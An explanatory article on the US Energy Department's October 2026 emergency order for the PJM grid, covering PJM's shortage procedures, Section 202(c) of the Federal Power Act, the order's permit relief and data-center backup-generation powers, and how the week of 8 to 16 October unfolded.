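# The October 2026 US Emergency Order on the PJM Grid and Data Centers' Backup Power

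## How a grid operator handles a power shortage, and what the Energy Department can order

On 12 October 2026 the US Department of Energy issued Order No. 202-26-50, an emergency order for the electricity grid that serves all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C. It was in force from 13 to 16 October. The order allowed the grid's operator, PJM Interconnection, to run power plants beyond the limits in their permits. It also allowed PJM to make data centers and other large customers switch from the grid to their own backup generators, as a last resort before rolling blackouts. PJM never required data centers to do this. The order built on the routine PJM follows when electricity runs short, and the department issued it under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 provision that lets the federal government direct the operation of the grid in an emergency.

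### Why the grid needs reserves

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power plants have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The large generators across the eastern half of the country turn in step, at a speed that produces alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Small dips are routine, but in a deep one, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers to stop the fall. PJM (2026) puts the danger point at 57.5 hertz in Manual 13, its emergency operations manual, because generating stations begin to disconnect from the grid at that frequency and make the shortage worse.

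Engineers measure the flow of electricity in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. PJM's grid serves about 65 million people, and demand during the October emergency peaked at about 108 GW, according to kilovar1959, who writes a newsletter about the power grid. That works out to one megawatt for roughly every 600 people, including the power used by shops, offices and factories as well as homes. On that basis, a data center that draws 50 MW, the threshold for a large load in PJM's new registry, uses as much power as 30,000 people. In the summer of 2026, demand on PJM's grid passed 160 GW.

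PJM's dispatchers decide which power plants run and how much each produces, normally taking the cheapest offers first. PJM doesn't own the plants or the power lines, and the utilities that own the lines carry out its instructions. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), an earlier emergency order for PJM issued in May, describes PJM's two formal roles. As balancing authority, PJM keeps supply and demand matched in real time, and as reliability coordinator, it is the highest operating authority in its area. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), writes the mandatory standards for both roles.

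Power plants can fail without notice, and the failure of a big one can take a gigawatt of supply offline. PJM therefore keeps spare capacity, grouped by how quickly it can respond. Synchronized reserve is power that generators already running in step with the grid can add, or that customers can stop using, within ten minutes. Primary reserve also includes offline plants that can start within ten minutes. A slower reserve has 30 minutes to respond. Primary reserve must at least equal the largest possible single loss of supply, and at least half of it must already be spinning.

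For the 30-minute reserve that it schedules a day ahead, PJM uses a simple formula:

reserve = forecast peak load × (load forecast error + forced outage rate)

The forecast error counts only days when PJM underestimated demand, since an overestimate leaves power to spare. PJM sets it at the 80th percentile of those underestimates over three years. The outage rate is a three-year average of the breakdowns that owners reported after 6 p.m. the day before. If the forecast error were 2 percent and the outage rate 3 percent, PJM would need 5 GW of reserve for a forecast peak of 100 GW.

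A shortage reduces the grid's reserves well before anyone loses power. On the two tightest evenings of October 2026, kilovar1959, who keeps a precise frequency meter at home, saw readings within 0.04 hertz of 60 throughout. Yet on one of those evenings, reserve prices stayed for an hour at the penalty level for falling below the reserve requirement. PJM's emergency steps therefore depend mostly on how much reserve remains.

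### From the Capacity Advisory to rolling blackouts

PJM sends four kinds of messages in a shortage. Advisories and alerts go out a day or more ahead so that people can prepare. Warnings go out in real time and usually come before an action, which is an instruction that someone has to carry out. The manual gives the steps in their most probable order, but dispatchers may skip, combine or reorder them if the situation calls for it.

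The earliest notice is the Capacity Advisory, which PJM introduced in June 2026 and tries to issue three to five days in advance. PJM issues it when available capacity is getting close to the sum of the forecast peak, the day-ahead reserve and the net flow of power to and from its neighbors. Plant owners then update their availability for the next seven days and report anything that might hold a unit back, such as low fuel or an environmental limit. Demand response programs pay customers to use less grid power on request, and the companies that enroll those customers tell them to be ready.

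The advisory covers possible shortages that occur without a hot or cold weather alert. PJM's capacity emergencies used to come during systemwide alerts of this kind, the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, noted when the change took effect. PJM now expects that reserves may run short in weather too mild to trigger either alert, because plants have retired and demand has grown.

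At this stage PJM also considers recalling plants and lines from maintenance. Owners do much of this work in spring and autumn, the shoulder season, when demand is usually mild, so a lot of capacity could be recalled in October. But recalls are slow, because a crew can't reassemble a dismantled turbine and have it running by the next evening. PJM asks owners for the earliest date each unit could return. It has a separate alert for plants that are intact but slow to start, which gives owners up to six days' notice to get a unit to the point where it can be online within 48 hours.

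PJM issues a Maximum Generation Emergency/Load Management Alert (Maximum Generation Alert for short) a day or more before an expected shortage. It does so when its plan for the day includes output that plants hold back for emergencies, or when it expects to use demand response. Owners of plants and lines check what maintenance and testing they can postpone, and suspend any high-risk tests. PJM also declares Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) level 1 on the three-level NERC scale that grid operators use to tell one another how serious their situation is. Level 1 means that every available resource is already scheduled and the operator is worried about keeping its reserves. At this stage, no customer has lost power or had to do anything.

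If the forecast gets worse, PJM also issues a Primary Reserve Alert. Owners then tell PJM which of their plants face environmental restrictions, and may ask the regulator for a temporary variance. PJM supplies a forecast of load and capacity, the length of time the variance would be needed, and the likelihood of blackouts in the area. Each owner has to apply separately, and the regulator can refuse. An order under Section 202(c) can give the same relief to a list of plants at once.

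On the day of a shortage, PJM's first step is demand response, in which it calls on registered customers to cut their electricity use for at least an hour. Customers get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, depending on how much they need. Joining the program is voluntary, but customers who join must cut their use when called during the hours they signed up for. The public alert level depends on whether PJM calls for pre-emergency or emergency reductions. A pre-emergency call leaves the grid at EEA 1, as PJM clarified in its manual in September 2025. An emergency call raises the level to EEA 2, which means the operator can no longer meet its expected energy requirements and has started to manage demand. PJM may also ask its members to consider public appeals to save electricity.

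Several further steps squeeze out what is left:

- PJM warns its members that primary reserve has fallen below the requirement, and checks that every available plant is on the schedule.
- It orders plants above their normal economic maximum, buys emergency power from its members and neighbors, and recalls exports. If losing those exports would force a neighbor into blackouts, PJM tries to be flexible, unless it needs the power to prevent blackouts of its own.
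- It warns of a possible voltage reduction, and power stations cut their own non-critical use.
- Utilities switch off non-essential lights and equipment in their own offices.
- In a sudden emergency, such as the loss of a large plant, PJM can tell every generator to go to full output and every demand response customer it dispatches to cut immediately. The manual calls this the Deploy All Resources Action and lists it as step 7.

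Compulsory backup generation comes after step 7 and before the warning of blackouts. PJM added it to the manual in June 2026, in the same revision as the Capacity Advisory. The idea dates from talks during Winter Storm Fern in late January, according to *Manual 13, Emergency Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), a presentation by PJM's senior manager for dispatch.

PJM can use the procedure only while an Energy Department order is in effect. It posts a notice beforehand that it may request an order, so that utilities can contact their large customers. It then sends the utilities that own the transmission lines a warning with the number of megawatts it expects to need. When PJM calls for action, those utilities pass the instruction to the local distribution companies and suppliers, who pass it to the data centers. The data centers are to be running on their own generators within 15 minutes of PJM's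 call to the utilities, including the time the instruction takes to reach them. PJM calls on all the available large loads in zones that are short of power before it turns to zones with spare capacity. A parallel version of the procedure deals with overloaded lines.

Unlike demand response, the backup procedure does not require a data center's agreement, and it gives 15 minutes' notice rather than at least 30.

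PJM also chose to have data centers switch to their generators before households see any drop in voltage. Ordinarily, it could lower the voltage on local lines by 5 percent, which slightly reduces demand everywhere. Under the backup procedure, it does not use this measure first, because the relief a voltage cut can provide counts toward its reserves. In recent tests, the cut lowered demand by only 0.7 percent across the region, or about 750 MW at October's peak.

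When it calls on the backup generators, PJM also issues a Manual Load Dump Warning and declares EEA 3. PJM's test for this level is whether it can still meet its minimum reserve for a sudden loss of supply, so every customer can still be connected when it is declared. EEA 3 is often described, fairly, as a sign that blackouts are imminent or under way. Utilities use the time before any blackouts to prepare to disconnect customers. If the shortage continues, PJM can then lower the voltage.

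The last step is load shedding. PJM works out which zones are short and by how much, and the utilities there have five minutes to disconnect at least as much load as it orders. PJM may not black out one zone merely to cover a shortage of capacity in another. The utilities' plans must give priority to hospitals, police and fire stations, emergency call centers, wastewater plants, telecommunications and the gas facilities that feed power plants. Where they can, the utilities rotate the cuts among areas, which is why they are called "rolling blackouts".

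### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

The main paragraph of Section 202(c) has not changed since Congress enacted it in 1935. As worded in the U.S. Code, it applies during any war in which the United States is engaged, and whenever "the Commission" determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, plants, lines, or fuel or water for the plants, or "other causes". The Commission may then, on its own initiative and without a hearing, require "such temporary connections of facilities and such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity as it judges best for the emergency and the public. If the parties can't agree on who pays whom, it can settle the terms afterwards.

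The code still refers to "the Commission," meaning the Federal Power Commission, which no longer exists. When Congress set up the Department of Energy in 1977, most federal oversight of the electricity system went to the new FERC, but Congress gave the emergency power to the Secretary of Energy. A cabinet member therefore decides whether an emergency exists, without a vote by an independent commission.

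The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a report by the research arm of Congress, interprets the section as covering almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates. However, the verbs in the statute concern producing and moving electricity, not consuming it. The 2026 backup orders apply to data centers through the term "generation". In the May order, the Department of Energy treated a customer's standby engines and batteries as generation resources and required them to operate, which reduces the customer's draw on the grid.

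The Department's 1981 regulations, which still apply, narrow the meaning of an emergency somewhat. The eCFR's *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity*, the online text of the federal rules, defines an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". Storms, breakdowns, sudden jumps in demand, fuel shortages and a regulatory action that takes a plant out of use all qualify. A long shortage caused by bad planning can also qualify, but the utility must then make firm arrangements of its own so that it doesn't need repeated emergency orders. When it issued the rules, the Department wrote that a utility must solve long-term problems itself. The limits of what counts as an emergency came into legal dispute in 2025, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant from retiring.

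Utilities, state regulators, state energy agencies and governors can request an order, and the Department can also act without a request. An applicant must provide daily peak loads for the past 30 days and projections for the length of the emergency, describe what it has done to reduce demand and obtain power through voluntary arrangements, and show that it can't otherwise supply its firm customers. Anyone named in the application as a source of help has three days to respond, but the Department may issue the order without waiting, as it would have to in most weather emergencies.

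For eighty years, the section had no rule for a plant owner whose permit forbade running the plant when a federal order required it. Congress added four paragraphs in December 2015 to deal with this conflict. If an order may conflict with a federal, state or local environmental rule, the Department must limit it to the hours that the emergency requires. It must also keep the order consistent with the rule as far as practicable and minimize environmental harm. Anything an owner does that is necessary to comply with the order does not count as a violation of the environmental law, so regulators can't fine the owner for it and citizens can't sue. If a court later overturns the order, the owner is still protected for actions already taken.

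An order that conflicts with an environmental rule expires after 90 days at most. The Department can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and the statute doesn't limit the number of renewals. For each renewal, the Department must consult the federal agency with expertise in the affected environmental interest and include the conditions that agency considers necessary. The Department may drop a condition that would stop the order from working, but it must publicly explain why. These rules don't apply to other orders, whose length the statute limits only with the word "temporary".

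The government rarely used Section 202(c) before 2025. One compilation cited by the Congressional Research Service lists 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them connected with World War II. The Service's table lists 16 events from 2000 through 2024, ten of them storms or heat waves, with none after Hurricane Ike in 2008 until 2017. It lists 23 events in the 21 months from January 2025 to 1 October 2026.

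The older orders either directed particular generators to run when the grid needed them or temporarily connected the main Texas grid to its neighbors. They lasted anywhere from a few hours to, with repeated renewals, almost 21 months. In September 2023, an order for Texas covered four hours on each of two days and let one coal unit and 16 gas units exceed their pollution limits in those hours if the grid needed them. A series of orders let two coal units in Virginia run in breach of mercury limits from June 2017 to March 2019, while a transmission project that would relieve the need for them was being built. The Virginia orders began as a response to a shortage of transmission lines, and long-running emergency orders therefore existed before 2025.

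PJM had used the section for a sudden shortage during Winter Storm Elliott. On 24 December 2022, it forecast that it would not have enough power for its firm customers over three days, and asked for permission to run plants up to their maximum output despite emissions and other permit limits (Department of Energy, 2023). The October 2026 order provides similar permit relief. The Congressional Research Service points to no precedent before January 2026 for the authority over customers' backup generators, and calls this use "seemingly novel".

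## The order of 12 October 2026, provision by provision

Order No. 202-26-50 "directs" PJM to dispatch the listed power plants and "authorizes" it to call on the backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's press release announcing the order, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026). The department had combined the same two powers in an order of 14 July. It did so again on 1 September, according to its web page on that order, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

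PJM had discretion over both powers, because it had to run the listed plants only "as needed". T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* overstated this duty by describing the order as telling PJM exactly which plants it must turn on or keep running. PJM could also decide never to call on the data centers, but if it called on them, they probably had to comply.

That last point rests on the Department of Energy's 3 July order, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which dealt only with backup generation. Its paragraph A authorizes PJM to direct the generators, and its paragraph B "requires the operation" of them. The October order seems to follow the same template, because Hindustan Times' *US announces power grid emergency in 13 states* quotes a sentence from the October order about PJM's role that matches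 a footnote in the July order word for word. The October clauses therefore probably read much like the July ones, although any single clause could differ.

### PJM's application and the emergency finding

PJM applied for the order on Sunday 11 October. It forecast demand "at or around 111,500 MW (or higher)" for Tuesday 13 October, according to *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October* (Hayek, 2026). It expected 61,591 MW of generation to be out of service, equal to more than half of the forecast demand. It expected to be within 900 MW of its reserve margin on Wednesday 14 October.

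A large nuclear reactor produces more than the 900 MW cushion, so losing one that Wednesday would have left PJM short of the reserves it must hold against the next failure. PJM expected the worst strain in the zones served by Baltimore Gas and Electric; Pepco, which covers Washington and its suburbs; and Dominion, whose territory includes Northern Virginia's data centers.

The forecast looks odd beside the summer's. Bryson (2026), in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, PJM's application of 1 September, gave a demand forecast of about 152,000 MW, with outages of around 15,000 MW. Demand in October was going to be 40 GW lower, but outages were going to be over 46 GW higher. Adding demand and outages gives about 167 GW for September and 173 GW for October, so on this crude measure a mild week in autumn asked more of PJM's fleet than a heatwave did. (The sum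 leaves out trade with neighboring grids, and PJM had heavy export commitments in September.)

Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, signed the order the next day. He found an emergency on the grounds in the statute: a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, and a shortage of the facilities that generate or transmit it. In its May order for PJM, the Department of Energy had mentioned only generation facilities. The wider wording suits October, when utilities had taken many transmission lines out of service as well.

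Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026), a report by an Argentine news site, lists four causes from the signed order:

- high demand for the time of year
- a high rate of plant outages for autumn maintenance
- scheduled work on transmission lines
- limits on bringing in power from neighboring systems

Owners had scheduled the plant and line work in advance, during a maintenance season that runs from mid-September to early December. This fits a little awkwardly with the Department's own regulations, which define an emergency as an unexpected shortage. The unexpected part was the weather, which the order's account of the forecast calls "unseasonably warm". Demand of 111,500 MW is high only for October and is roughly 50 GW below the summer's peak. The finding makes sense only if the weather and the maintenance are considered together, since PJM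 could have met that demand easily in July, but in October much of the fleet was down for maintenance.

### Running listed plants beyond their permits

Some power plants can physically run but have used up what their permits allow. PJM calls the plants an order covers "Specified Resources" and lists them in an attachment, Exhibit A, with the restriction each one faces. PJM's *Exhibit A* (2026), the list for the September order, includes a 500 MW gas plant at Cordova, Illinois, with 12-month limits on nitrogen oxides, carbon dioxide and sulfur dioxide. It also includes four generating units at Hazelton, Pennsylvania, totaling 145 MW, which had enough purified water to run for 33 hours. Turbines of this type often inject purified water to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions, so a plant that runs out may have to stop or violate its permit.

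Power plants tend to reach their annual limits late in the year, after a hot summer. Unit 4 at the Wagner plant in Maryland may burn oil for only 438 hours a year, or 5 percent of the time. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) reports that by August, PJM estimated the unit had no hours left for 2026. The Department has issued a series of emergency orders specifically for that unit.

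In *DOE 202c Emergency Order Specified Resources*, a PJM presentation from August, Baker and Helm (2026) told participants that listed generators should keep following PJM's normal dispatch and that an order is not an instruction to operate at full load. Under the September order, PJM also told owners each day whether it needed their plants. In *Posting 105490* (2026), a notice from the afternoon of 3 September, PJM said that it would need the listed plants on 4 September and would give an update the following day.

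The July heatwave gives an idea of what share of listed units PJM uses. One order that month covered 594 generating units at 51 plants, with about 20.4 GW of capacity. Roughly one in six (94 units, with about 3.25 GW) ran past a permit limit, for a total of 1,107 hours, or an average of about 12 hours for each of those units.

PJM can also add plants to the list after the Department has signed the order. In its September application, PJM asked that the order cover any plant it later found necessary once it emailed the Department an updated Exhibit A, without a separate order. The list for the 14 July order had reached its fourth version by 16 July. PJM said in its application that the owners of the listed plants did not oppose the relief, so this part of the arrangement is more like a waiver they are willing to accept than a command.

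The treatment of pollution totals may matter as much to an owner as the permission to run. Many permits cap emissions over a rolling period, such as the previous 12 months. If the October emissions counted toward that total, a plant that helped in the emergency could be unable to run in January. According to Infobae, the October order excluded a plant's emissions during the four days from its running total. In September, PJM had asked for the same treatment for 12-month and 30-day averages, covering hours of operation and fuel burned as well as emissions.

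These provisions could do little about the 61,591 MW of outages, because the first power the order granted could add only working plants that lacked the permission they needed to run.

### The power over backup generators

In its applications for the second power, PJM cites a letter on backup generation that Wright sent to grid operators in January. A command to run the generators has to pass through several organizations. The Secretary's order binds PJM, and the 3 July version also binds the backup generators directly, since its opening paragraph directs both to comply. The utilities in between have a lesser role. The October order lets PJM "call upon" transmission owners and local distribution companies, but PJM gives the direction. PJM's September application asked that these utilities take "lawful actions" to carry out the order and help customers bring their generators online, but it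 did not specify which actions would be lawful. The 3 July order also does not specify whether a utility may open the breaker on a data center that fails to respond.

PJM could use the power only during an EEA 3 or as a last resort before declaring one. By then, under the NERC standard quoted in the 3 July order, it had to have brought every available generator online and activated demand response. It also had to have recalled its committed exports, according to Infobae.

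The phrase "before declaring" gives PJM a choice of timing, but PJM's manual mostly removes that choice by having PJM declare EEA 3 when it calls on the generators. Bryson, PJM's senior vice president for operations, wrote in the application that led to the May order that PJM first asked for the power so that it could either avoid EEA 3 or make it less severe. The wording of the October order allows for both purposes.

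The October order covers almost any backup equipment, "whether auxiliary, standby, directly-connected, battery storage, or other", as quoted by Hindustan Times. The equipment does not have to be synchronized to the grid. The order therefore also covers the many data center diesel generators that start only after the building has separated from the grid. The 3 July order requires customers to stop taking power from the grid, but does not require anyone to send power to it.

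The order is less specific about which customers it covers. The quoted passage refers to data centers, including those of hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud computing sites), and to "other large load industrial and commercial customer sites". The 3 July order uses the same phrase without giving a size in megawatts. Three days before Wright signed the October order, FERC approved PJM's 50 MW registry, which will record where each facility is and how fast its demand will grow, as T&D World reported. PJM could hardly have filled in the registry by the following Tuesday, so during the October emergency it would have had to rely mainly on what utilities knew about their own customers.

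The total power available is also uncertain. The Department of Energy estimated in its October release that more than 35 GW of unused backup generation remained available nationwide. If a large share of that were in PJM's area, it would far exceed the 900 MW cushion in the forecast. But the release gives no regional figure and does not separate out generators that PJM could not have used, such as those at hospitals.

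### Exempt sites

According to Infobae, the October order excludes the backup generators of hospitals, 911 centers, air traffic control, national defense, water plants and gas pipelines. Those generators remain reserved for the sites they serve. The 3 July list also includes homeland security, first responders, wastewater plants and the systems that gather gas from wells, and it ends with "other similar facilities".

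If a site on the list loses power, people may die or the shortage may get worse. A hospital that burns its diesel to help the grid at six o'clock may not have it for a blackout at midnight. Gas facilities are on the list because many power plants burn gas straight from the pipeline, so trouble at a compressor station can take generation off the grid.

The 3 July exemption is harder to apply to data centers, because a commercial site in Northern Virginia might host a hospital's patient records, an emergency dispatch system or military software alongside video streaming. The exemption covers any backup generator "serving a critical reliability or backup need". Its list of examples suggests that an ordinary data center does not qualify, although the phrase alone could cover nearly every backup generator, since owners buy them to meet critical backup needs. For a mixed site, the July text does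 not specify whether part of the building can be exempt, or who should decide in the 15 minutes that PJM's procedure allows.

### Pollution conditions and reports

To limit environmental harm, as the statute requires, the 3 July order lets backup generators run only at the times and within the parameters that PJM sets. It also requires compliance with monitoring, reporting and recordkeeping rules "to the maximum extent feasible". So a data center could exceed a limit on running hours if PJM told it to, but it would still have to record the hours.

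In September, PJM asked the Department to let large loads use their backup generation despite any federal, state or local environmental limit. However, its request about running totals covered only the Specified Resources, the plants in Exhibit A. The July order does not address whether emergency hours count toward the annual limit in a data center's permit, and Infobae's account of the October exclusion concerns power plants. The statute would still protect operation during the emergency hours, but it is less clear whether those hours would reduce how much the center could run its backup generators for the rest of the year.

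Under the 3 July order, PJM must report to the Department by the day after it directs any backup generators to run, and must list them all. The Department may then ask for more information, including about environmental effects. In its September application, PJM promised a similar report for listed plants. During the July heatwave, it sent daily reports of the hours above permit limits.

The public learns much more about the plants than about the backup generators. In September, PJM committed to posting Exhibit A with each plant's municipality. The July order requires the list of backup generators to be sent to the Department but does not require anyone to publish it, so people living beside diesel generators might receive no official notice of why they were running.

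Under the Wagner order of November, relief from the operating limit does not excuse the unit from paying emission fees or buying any offsets or allowances it owes. Neither the Department's October release nor the press reports mention a similar clause in the October order.

### Who pays, and why backup generators are not capacity

The 3 July order sets no price for backup power. It directs each affected party to file with FERC any changes to its tariffs (the official schedules of prices and terms for a service) needed to carry out the order. It also states that "rate recovery is available" under Section 202(c), meaning that a party can seek payment through regulated rates. A data center called on by PJM would therefore start burning diesel without knowing how much of the cost it would recover, or from whom.

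PJM can pay for the same generators another way, through demand response. The companies that enroll demand response customers can add a generator to Exhibit A even if its permit allows it to run only under an emergency order. Baker and Helm explained in August that when PJM then calls on the customer, the drop in grid use can earn emergency energy payments and count toward the customer's performance. The customer needs the right type of registration to receive the payments.

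A diesel engine could therefore run for either of two reasons on the same evening. If its owner had enrolled it in demand response, it would run earlier, under existing payment rules. If not, it might run later under the order, with shorter notice, and its owner would have to argue a claim for payment at FERC. This difference gives data centers some reason to enroll, if they think PJM is likely to call on them at all.

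The 3 July order also states that a backup generator subject to the order "shall not be considered a capacity resource". PJM buys capacity at auctions, paying power plants and demand response providers in advance to be available when supplies run short, and it can penalize those that don't deliver. Being subject to the order doesn't entitle a data center to these payments or expose it to these penalties. PJM also can't count the data center's generators as part of the supply it has secured for the region.

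The reason given in the July text is that the order rests on a shortage of facilities. The logic seems to be that counting emergency backup power as ordinary capacity would reduce, on paper, the shortage that justified the order. PJM might then buy less from power plants and need the emergency power more often. Enrollment in demand response complicates this, because demand response providers can sell capacity, and the August guidance lets a generator that runs only under an emergency order help a customer meet its demand response commitment.

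The October order probably repeats the clauses on capacity status and cost recovery, because the orders share wording elsewhere. This is uncertain, since the Department's release doesn't mention either subject, and neither do Infobae, Hayek or Hindustan Times.

### Expiry and renewal

The October order lasted four days, ending when PJM expected the warm weather to ease. The statute allows up to 90 days. PJM could seek a renewal if the emergency continued, but only before the order expired.

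During the July heatwave, the Department renewed its backup generation order on the day PJM asked. PJM requested an extension on 3 July to the end of 6 July, and Wright signed one that lasted until the end of 7 July. When such an order lapses, the generators are again subject to all the usual laws, but the duty to report what happened under the order still applies.

### A data center in Virginia, step by step

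PJM never called on a data center in October, so this example is hypothetical. A 60 MW data center in Northern Virginia, on Dominion's lines, has 24 diesel generators of 3 MW each. Twenty can carry the whole site, and four are spares. Suppose two large power plants fail on the evening of Wednesday 14 October, after PJM has already used its demand response and brought every available plant online.

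Before the call, PJM posts a notice under its manual that it may use backup generation, and warns Dominion how many megawatts it expects to need. Dominion contacts its large customers. If the data center's operator believes the site is exempt, this is the time to say so. The July text doesn't name an official to hear the claim or set a deadline for an answer.

At 6:00 p.m., PJM calls on the large loads in the zones that are short of power, including Dominion's, and declares EEA 3. Dominion passes the instruction to the data center. PJM's manual allows 15 minutes from PJM's call, so if Dominion takes six minutes to reach the night manager, the center has nine left.

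At 6:15 p.m., the engines are running, and the center's switching equipment has moved the building onto their power. Dominion's lines now carry 60 MW less, though the center sends no power to the grid. Fifteen centers of this size would free up 900 MW, as much as the entire cushion PJM had forecast for that day.

The data center's operator might refuse to leave the grid because it fears a failed transfer. The 3 July order requires the generators to run, but it contains no penalty, no inspection and no procedure for a center whose engines won't start. The Federal Power Act has general penalties for violating orders made under it, but any such case would come long after that evening. PJM would still have to find the 60 MW somewhere else that night.

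The center stays on its generators for as long as PJM needs it to, in this case from 6:15 to 8:45 p.m. Running for two and a half hours at 60 MW would take about 10,500 gallons of diesel, at a typical rate of about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. The July order sets no maximum run time and has no rule for a center that is running low on fuel. The operator logs the hours and the fuel for the state regulator.

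**8:45 p.m.** Demand has fallen, and PJM ends the emergency call. Under the 3 July order, the center may then take "sufficient time for orderly ramp down", consistent with industry practice. The operator therefore does not have to switch back abruptly, and the engines may run for a while after the emergency ends. The order does not specify how many minutes this may take or the sequence in which centers return to the grid. If 40 centers like this one returned at once, PJM would have to find 2,400 MW immediately, so in practice it and the utilities would need to stagger them.

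On Thursday 15 October, PJM sends the Department a list of every backup generator it directed to run, including the data center's. The data center adds up the cost of fuel and engine wear, then subtracts what it saved by not buying grid power that evening. To recover the difference, it has to find or propose a rate at FERC under which someone owes it the money. It also has to ask Virginia's environmental regulator whether the two and a half hours its generators ran count against its permit for the year.

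## What happened on the PJM grid from 8 to 16 October 2026

On Thursday 8 October, PJM sent its members a Capacity Advisory for the following Monday and Tuesday. PJM (2026) noted in its public announcement the next day that it had never used the procedure before. It expected demand to peak at about 102 GW on Monday and 104 GW on Tuesday, with about 70 GW of generation out of service. Dajewski told a members' meeting on 8 October that so much planned work was typical for the season.

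The demand forecast then rose quickly. By Monday afternoon PJM expected 112.4 GW on Tuesday, over 8 GW more than in the advisory.

On Sunday 11 October, the day it applied for the federal order, PJM recalled every generator out on a maintenance ticket. The recall took effect at noon on Wednesday, too late to help on Tuesday. But owners had already canceled or cut short other work, and by Monday PJM (2026) expected about 62 GW to be out. PJM also extended the advisory to Wednesday and issued a Maximum Generation Alert for Tuesday, which did not require customers to do anything. Wright signed the emergency order the same day.

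### Tuesday 13 October

PJM extended the alert to Wednesday and called on demand response to get through the afternoon peak and the hours around sunset. This was a pre-emergency call, so the grid stayed at EEA 1. According to PJM's *Operations Update* (2026) from that afternoon, PJM also recalled its non-firm exports, which are sales to neighboring grids that it may interrupt when it needs the power.

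The spot price at PJM's Western Hub, a common reference point for traders, rose to $1,021 per megawatt-hour (MWh), according to UA.News' *Electricity prices in the PJM grid exceeded $1,000 per MWh*, which draws on reports by OilPrice and Bloomberg. That was more than twice the price set a day earlier for that hour. The average real-time price in the first half of 2026 was $72.54 per MWh, according to Monitoring Analytics' *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE* (2026), a release by the independent monitor of PJM's markets.

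The tightest hour came after demand had peaked. According to kilovar1959, the price of reserves jumped at 5:55 p.m. from 14 cents to between $300 and $600 per MWh, as PJM began to use a small cushion it keeps above its reserve requirement. At 6:55 p.m. the price reached $850, the penalty for falling short of the requirement itself, and stayed there for an hour. In the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion area it peaked at $1,125. At 7:18 p.m. electricity cost $1,733 per MWh across PJM and $2,207 in Baltimore.

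Demand was still above 106 GW during that hour, and solar output had fallen to almost zero. Scheduled exports also rose by 1.4 GW, mostly to New York and to MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South. Those exports ended at 7:55 p.m., and the shortage prices disappeared within 15 minutes. PJM had recalled its non-firm exports that day, so these were probably firm sales, which it had committed to deliver.

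### Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October

Traders expected Wednesday to be worse. The day-ahead price rose 28 percent to an average of $295.83 per MWh, the highest since mid-July. PJM raised its demand forecast to 113.3 GW and called on demand response again.

The evening was easier, and reserve prices never passed $152. PJM had just over half as much solar output to replace at sundown as on Tuesday, and it had switched from net exports to net imports of 1 to 2 GW. MISO alone was sending it about 2.8 GW. At 5:45 p.m. PJM posted a notice that it did not expect emergency conditions to continue past that day.

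Demand peaked at about 108 GW that week, 4 to 5 GW below the forecasts for Tuesday and Wednesday. Some of that difference must have come from demand response, but PJM's updates don't give the size of the customers' cuts.

PJM used the first power in the federal order by telling owners on both days that it needed the listed plants, which allowed those plants to run past their permit limits. It is less clear how many did so, since only about one in six of the listed units went over a limit in July. Unit 4 at the Wagner plant (397 MW) had separate permission under an order that ran from 20 August to 17 November.

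PJM did not use the second power. In *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, an account of the week, PJM's executive director of system operations confirmed that PJM had not directed any backup generation in October or earlier in the year (Souder, 2026). The grid never went beyond EEA 1.

The order remained in force until the end of Friday 16 October, two days after PJM last needed it. That day, PJM issued another Capacity Advisory, for Monday 19 October. It expected demand of only 94.6 GW but about 72 GW of generation to be out of service, according to that day's *Operations Update* (2026).

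### What the 900 MW meant

For 14 October, PJM forecast a margin of 900 MW above its reserve requirement. One widely shared social media post warned that the grid could have as little as 900 MW of cushion left, but that figure did not include the reserves themselves.

A rough calculation shows the difference. In its winter outlook, published three weeks later, PJM (2026) gave its operational capacity as 182.4 GW. PJM's application for the order put outages at 61.6 GW, which leaves 120.8 GW. On Monday, PJM forecast a peak of 112.3 GW for Wednesday. It also expected to export a net 1.8 GW in the tightest hour, according to kilovar1959. So, in gigawatts:

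182.4 − 61.6 − 112.3 − 1.8 = 6.7

PJM's projection on Wednesday morning also left 6.7 GW at the peak. The exact match is partly luck, because the inputs come from different days and the sum ignores wind and solar output at that hour, but the sum gives the right scale. If 6.7 GW was the whole margin and 900 MW was the part above the requirement, PJM was planning to hold about 5.8 GW in reserve. That is about 5 percent of the forecast peak, which is plausible under the day-ahead reserve formula in PJM's manual.

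PJM could have lost a 900 MW plant on Wednesday evening without cutting off any customers. The loss would have left it at the edge of its reserve requirement, and a second failure would have pushed it below that requirement. PJM could then have taken further steps, such as calling on emergency demand response and buying emergency power from its neighbors. PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) counted about 7.8 GW of contracted demand response, though customers may not be able to cut demand as much in October, when they use less air conditioning.

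Reserves also ran short on a different evening from the one forecast, on Tuesday, even though PJM's morning projection for that day left a margin of 9.9 GW, over 3 GW more than Wednesday's. A margin at the daily peak includes plants that may take hours to start, while the reserves that PJM prices in real time have to respond within minutes. The peak margin is also a poor guide to an hour when the sun has set and exports are rising.

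### Why 110 GW was hard to serve

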